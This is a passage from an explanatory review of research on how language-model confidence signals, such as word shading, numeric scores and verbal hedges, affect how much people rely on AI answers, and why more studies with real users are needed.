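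The shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for the whole answer or for each step didn't, but they made people less confident in their own answers. None of the three signals reliably improved accuracy. The scores for each step also led people to do less independent checking. In this case a more detailed signal partly replaced checking, which is a serious problem for the idea that people will use confidence signals to decide what to check.

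The experiment doesn't show that the level of detail caused these effects, because the signals also differed in other ways. The word shading came from word probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's own estimates. The scores were also displayed differently, as a bar, a diagram and coloured text. The researchers chose typical methods for each level of detail and deliberately kept cases where the model was overconfident. Better signals might lead to better decisions, though people might still check less.

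Models can also express confidence in words instead of percentages, which suits ordinary conversation. But *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) reports that models and people attach substantially different levels of certainty to such phrases, so a reader could misread a model's "very likely". Percentages avoid that problem, but people in the interviews still disagreed about what the percentage measures.

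### Learning to use a confidence signal

With practice, people can learn to adjust for an AI system that is consistently overconfident or underconfident. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people learned to do this over 50 rounds of predicting whether a system was right, using its stated confidence.

Readers can therefore correct for some miscalibration themselves, which is another reason to value discrimination over calibration. Outside an experiment, though, people often don't find out whether an answer was right, so they may learn to make these corrections much more slowly. A model's overconfidence also varies by subject, so an adjustment learned on history questions may not work for medical ones.

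*Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024) also gives some grounds for optimism. In a preliminary study, 181 people took a multiple-choice exam with help from a small model and saw an estimate of its confidence in each answer. They considered whether the confidence was relatively high or low when deciding whether to use the answer. The researchers say more work is needed to separate the effect of calibration from how people choose to use the estimates.

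Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the confidence the AI system expressed. An overconfident system could therefore make its users overconfident too, and less likely to ask someone else for help.

### The case for more research with users

Most studies of confidence signals don't include tests with users. In *From Calibration to Collaboration*, Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 40 methods for measuring language models' uncertainty, all intended to help people make decisions. They argue that researchers keep improving scores on standard tests without knowing whether the improvements help anyone.

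Researchers examined 22 sets of questions that at least two of the methods' developers had used. Seventeen tested factual knowledge or common sense, and 15 were multiple choice, but factual questions made up only 6.3% of the requests in one large collection of real chatbot conversations. Only two of the sets were realistic and difficult enough for studying how people rely on a model, and none involved decisions where a mistake could do serious harm.

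The tests also mostly leave out uncertainty that better knowledge couldn't remove. Two patients with identical symptoms may have different illnesses, for example, so even an excellent model can't be sure which illness each has. Only one of the 22 sets deliberately included this kind of uncertainty, by using ambiguous questions. Devic and colleagues want developers to test their methods on a wider range of realistic tasks and to study how people use the results.

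*Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (2025) calls for research on ways to express uncertainty beyond a number. It also recommends that models ask follow-up questions when a user hasn't given enough information. If someone asks for the right dose of a medicine without giving the patient's age, asking for the age may help them more than an answer marked "60% confident".
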